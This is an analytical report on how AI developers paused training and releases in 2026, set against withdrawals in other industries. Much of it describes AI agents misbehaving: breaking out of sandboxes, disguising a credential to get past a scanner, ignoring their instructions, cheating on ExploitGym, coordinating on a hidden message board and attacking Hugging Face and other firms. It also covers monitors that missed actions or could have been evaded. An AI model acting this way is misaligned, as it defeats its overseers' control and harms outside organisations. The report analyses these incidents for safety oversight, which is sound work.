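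### Why a withdrawal may not last

A company that can withdraw a product in a day can usually bring it back just as quickly. Merck would have had to persuade regulators and doctors before it could sell Vioxx again, whereas OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to restore GPT-4o.

The cost of stopping can also rise after the stop, once customers notice what they have lost. Suppose an AI company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and 2% of them would cancel for a year if it removed a popular model, losing the company $48 million. If the company would bear $500 million of the possible harm, like the invented firm in the earlier example, its stopping threshold is 9.6%. If the protest is larger than expected and 6% would cancel, the loss rises to $144 million and the threshold to about 29%. A company that thought the probability of harm was 15% would withdraw the model on the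 first estimate and restore it on the second, without learning anything new about the danger.

User protest against a withdrawal is a poor guide to whether the product was safe. People may object because a model helped them through a difficult time or because they had become dependent on it, and they might write the same angry message in either case. As with the trial of the GPT-4o update, managers hear mainly from people who like the product, since people it harmed may not know it and people who never used it will not write.

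A company can make a withdrawal more durable by setting conditions for restarting at the time it stops. When California's DMV suspended Cruise's permit, it listed the requirements for getting the permit back, including an analysis of the accident's cause, proof that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why the company had not initially shared complete information. Vogt personally appealed to the department's director on the morning of the suspension, but this made no difference. OpenAI set no such conditions when it withdrew GPT-4o, and it restored access within days after users appealed.

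Giving users notice and a substitute may also reduce protest, as Character.AI tried to do with its shrinking time limit and new features for teenagers. But a product is easiest to give up before anyone has used it, and OpenAI had that advantage when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

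## How AI developers came to pause training and releases in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly suspended work on unreleased models. OpenAI withdrew one model from its own staff, halted training twice and shelved a release. Anthropic suspended some of its security tests and later postponed the training of its next model. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which are detailed but hard for outsiders to check.

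### The model that kept trying

In the first half of the year, OpenAI gave some staff an experimental model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated computing environment they worked in, but this one often kept looking for a way past those limits.

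In one test, the model was instructed to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on Slack. Under the public benchmark's rules, however, participants submit results on GitHub. The model followed those rules instead, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it. In another task, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly wrote that it was doing so for that reason.

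OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour before the model's internal release. The company withdrew the model from staff, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines a whole session, because steps that each look harmless can together do something nobody would have approved.

To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access based on its own tests. It did not publish how long the pause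 lasted or what it cost.

This was a good stop in several respects. The model had few users, the harm was slight, and OpenAI changed the model and its surroundings before restoring access. But the pause covered only that model, and research on others continued. OpenAI described the episode on 20 July and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access. On the same day, its security staff discovered that other work at the company had gone badly wrong.

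### The attack on Hugging Face

The trouble had started in May, during reinforcement learning training of several research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many copies of a model, called agents, worked on separate tasks in sandboxes. Most had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they shared a service that supplied software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left the first note there for others, asking for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet.

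An OpenAI team noticed agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the training continued. On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed, and the next day the security team opened an investigation. The team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed its security tests, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access and set up a new board.

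The tests came from ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for answers elsewhere. On 9 July, one broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. Two days later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

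By then most of them had already got the answer they needed by cheating, and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

METR (2026) investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Some agents refused, one wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

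Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the company's tests. On 19 July, OpenAI staff found the agents after an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems. By then the agents had full control of an internal research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. It traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

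How quickly OpenAI reacted depends on when one starts counting.

| Starting point | Date | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first message | 12 May | 68 days |
| An OpenAI team notices messages and internet access | Late May | About 8 weeks |
| Security staff open an investigation | 5 July | 14 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 3 days |
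| OpenAI's own alert fires | 19 July | Same day |

Late May seems the fairest starting point for judging the organisation, because its staff had by then seen the two behaviours that later made the attack possible. It may be too harsh a starting point for judging the individuals involved, who could not have known what a few odd messages would lead to. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signs. As at General Motors, the people who first saw the problem and the people who later had to deal with it did not share what they knew.

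### The August pause

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for model training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused all use of its frontier models in research where they could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided separately whether each piece of work could safely resume. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack, and moved staff to security and alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

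The best-known part of this response was the two-week pause in RL training that OpenAI announced on 18 August. The company attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to evidence that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also told the White House that it would delay the model's release, although it was not obliged to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

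OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". Smaller runs and evaluations continued, and the company prioritised safety and alignment work when it moved projects into the new environments. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of the pause, apart from an estimate of the extra computing needed for monitoring.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after it had traced the attack to its agents. It restarted the run once its own new safety and security requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. METR and Redwood had examined the agents' behaviour during the attack, but OpenAI made the decision to restart.

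OpenAI published some evidence that its newer model, Astra, was safer. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but some agents might still try when many are running. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, a score of zero would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%, or about 36 out of 1,200 agents.

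Outsiders also had to judge OpenAI's response from an incomplete record. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that one of the company's models had taken over a wiki page so that agents could communicate on it. OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. It has since been working on rules for disclosing such incidents.

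### The escape in September

Another agent reached the internet 23 days after the largest run restarted. It was being trained on a search task about someone who had published a blog post, and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account of what happened next. The agent's searches failed, so it tested its network access and found a gap in the filtering that let it send questions to a public chatbot. It asked for the capital of France to check the connection. After getting the right answer, it sent 18 more questions, of which 14 included clues from the task and four asked for other ways to reach the web.

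A safety case is a developer's argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected this. A member of staff acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and people were unsure whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts allows 30 minutes, so if it applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long.

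After stopping the run, OpenAI also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all work in which those models used tools. It permanently stopped training the model involved, although the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. The agent had sent a chatbot some strange questions, and nobody reported that the incident had harmed anyone outside the company.

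OpenAI announced the wider pause within five days of the escape, which happened on 20 September according to OpenAI's own report, as quoted by Business Standard. Other coverage supports that date. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, which reported on OpenAI's statement of 25 September, described the discovery as less than a week old. The headline of Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) placed the escape on the previous weekend, and 20 September was a Sunday. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI carried on for about three weeks before announcing the pause, but the report probably left out a zero.

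To find other weaknesses, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents used flaws unknown to OpenAI to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, this time without live internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which also fits an incident on 20 September. The wider pause may have been shorter, since OpenAI stopped the one run first and decided on the rest afterwards.

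After the escape, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, had asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this". Removing internet access altogether was more than a patch, because containment no longer relied on filters to block every route. But OpenAI was responsible for finding the flaws, repairing them and deciding when to restart. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so outsiders could not question the decision for three weeks.

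In a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

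During the September pause, news broke that OpenAI would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

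OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though its researchers could not prove that the model would harm anyone. Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the Challenger shuttle was unsafe either, but that launch went ahead. OpenAI's researchers had better evidence than the engineers, because they could observe the unwanted behaviour in tests. OpenAI also had less to lose, since GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and customers would not have to give anything up.

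OpenAI said it had to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders can't tell from that explanation how much the behaviour must improve before a release. The company could weigh the two differently later, perhaps after a rival's launch, and nobody outside could show that it had broken a rule.

### Anthropic's breaches and summer halts

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security evaluations. The evaluations were misconfigured, so models that should have attacked practice targets could reach real ones. Staff found the breaches, some of which dated back to April, by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

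A spot check would probably have missed the three breaches, so Anthropic had to examine its records on a large scale to find them. If each breach involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three. This partly excuses the delay, but it also means that the absence of known breaches before July was poor evidence of safety.

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic's two statements are compatible if the first referred only to a broad pause in training. Even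 so, the company had found some of its work too risky to continue unchanged.

Anthropic's chief executive soon argued for a wider slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents could do. The attack had caused little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier developer to act as though it had been attacked itself.

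Estimates of that size can justify an expensive delay even if it removes only a little of the risk. If the possible damage is $200 billion and a delay costs $2 billion, the delay is worthwhile for society if it lowers the probability of the damage by more than one percentage point. However, Amodei's forecast is speculative, and this calculation leaves out the benefits that the delay would postpone. A pause is also worth more when researchers can use the time well. Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

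### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of development, for its next model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic planned to use the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures show that the company did a lot of work, but they don't measure how much the danger fell,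 because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay. Earlier incidents must still have influenced it, because his first essay had named the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down, and he wrote that the new measures were in the same spirit. Anthropic seems to have acted on earlier accidents, both its own and other companies', without waiting for a new one.

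Anthropic had listed on the stock market 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. The timing has raised suspicion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, but after the listing it was presented as an example of responsible conduct. The post also argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when pretraining begins.

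The delay's appearance in the prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour. Companies risk legal penalties for making false statements to investors, so the delay is more likely to have been real. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay before it knew how its shares would trade. Amodei's first essay proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has since started working with some. These evaluators could in principle confirm when pretraining begins, but Anthropic still decides when its safeguards are good enough.

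Anthropic also continued to sell new products. According to Tech Trenches, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before the listing, and was holding back some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. The delay therefore mainly affected models that would have earned money later. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the Chinese lag. Index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on the afternoon of the announcement, which may explain part of the share price's rise of about 7% that day.

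### The 14-day wait

The third measure in November restricted the use of new models in AI research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for work intended to make future models more capable, but can still use it for alignment, security and safety research. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry.

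If a developer trained three such models a year, a 14-day wait would restrict the newest model for 42 days of the year, compared with 180 to 270 days under the proposed law. Researchers could keep using the previous model during that time, which would reduce the loss. The loss would be greater if each model were much better at research than the last, which is also when the wait would do the most good.

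A developer has some reason to accept a shorter wait when acting alone than it would want a law to require, since the law would also bind its rivals. But Anthropic has still not accepted the safeguard it considers appropriate for the industry. Two weeks may be too short to discover behaviour that appears only in long tasks, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

The exemption for safety research is sensible, since a pause is of little use if it stops the work that would make restarting safe. But it leaves a gap, because research that makes a model better at following long instructions could count as alignment and would probably also make the model more useful for building its successor. Anthropic decides whether such research is exempt.

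### Google, Meta and the other rivals

Google and Meta also had incidents. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its cyber abilities. It guessed passwords in one case and found publicly exposed login details in the other two. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had broken into another company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let the model reach the internet during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm.

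Four developers had similar accidents within a few months, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI's management alone was to blame. Their models were improving at breaking into computers, and the companies were testing this ability in environments that failed to contain them. Delays in disclosure may have made matters worse. If Google had disclosed its breaches in May, OpenAI's staff might have taken their own agents' unauthorised internet access more seriously at the end of that month.

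Rivals kept releasing models when one developer paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the escape at OpenAI and ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. A firm in OpenAI's position could reasonably fear that it would lose customers by pausing. But Anthropic had held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result. Both companies have therefore accepted some delay while a rival carried on, despite the competitive risk.

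### Prompt stops or late ones?

The pauses differed greatly in what set them off and how much they covered.

| Pause | Earlier warnings | Immediate trigger | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | None in the tests before internal use | Misbehaviour in limited internal use | Work on other models | Not published |
| OpenAI's RL training, summer | Agents' messages and internet access in late May | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Smaller runs and evaluations | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
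| OpenAI's most capable models, September | The Hugging Face attack | An agent reached a public chatbot | Work outside the scope of the pause | Up to 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The two incidents above | Researchers' concerns | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic's evaluations and RL environments | Breaches since April | The company's review of its records | Other research and releases | Several weeks for the RL environments |
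| Anthropic's next model | Its own breaches and OpenAI's | None, according to Amodei | Sales and other research | At least six weeks |

These firms acted quickly compared with older industries. OpenAI began to stop its tests on the day its own alert fired, and announced a much wider pause within five days of the September escape. By contrast, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. No new harm to outsiders immediately prompted the September pause or Anthropic's November delay, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. The companies used at least some of the time well, since OpenAI found previously unknown flaws that could have let other agents escape.

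The comparison with aviation is generous to AI developers, though, because halting a training run doesn't strand passengers. OpenAI's first large pause came only after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and about eight weeks after its staff had seen warning signs. Anthropic's summer halts likewise came after its models had breached three organisations, and in both cases the harm to outsiders finally made the danger undeniable.

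The pauses were also narrow, and the firms ended them on their own judgement. OpenAI's experience in September is the best evidence that this matters. It restarted its largest run because it considered its new requirements sufficient, but less than a month later it had to admit a gap in its controls. Its later repairs are hard to judge by results. If escapes happened on average once every 60 days, there would be about a 70% chance of seeing none in three weeks, so seeing none between the restart and the October announcement would have shown very little.

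The evidence suggests that OpenAI was slow to stop in July and quick to stop in September. The harm needed to prompt a stop seems to have fallen over the year. In the summer it took attacks on outside companies, later it took a handful of questions to a chatbot, and Anthropic then stopped without any new incident. The companies may have been learning, or they may have been responding to close public scrutiny, since a stop does less damage to a company's standing when legislators, employees and even rivals are calling for caution. The two explanations predict different behaviour once public attention fades, but attention was high during all the events up to early December.
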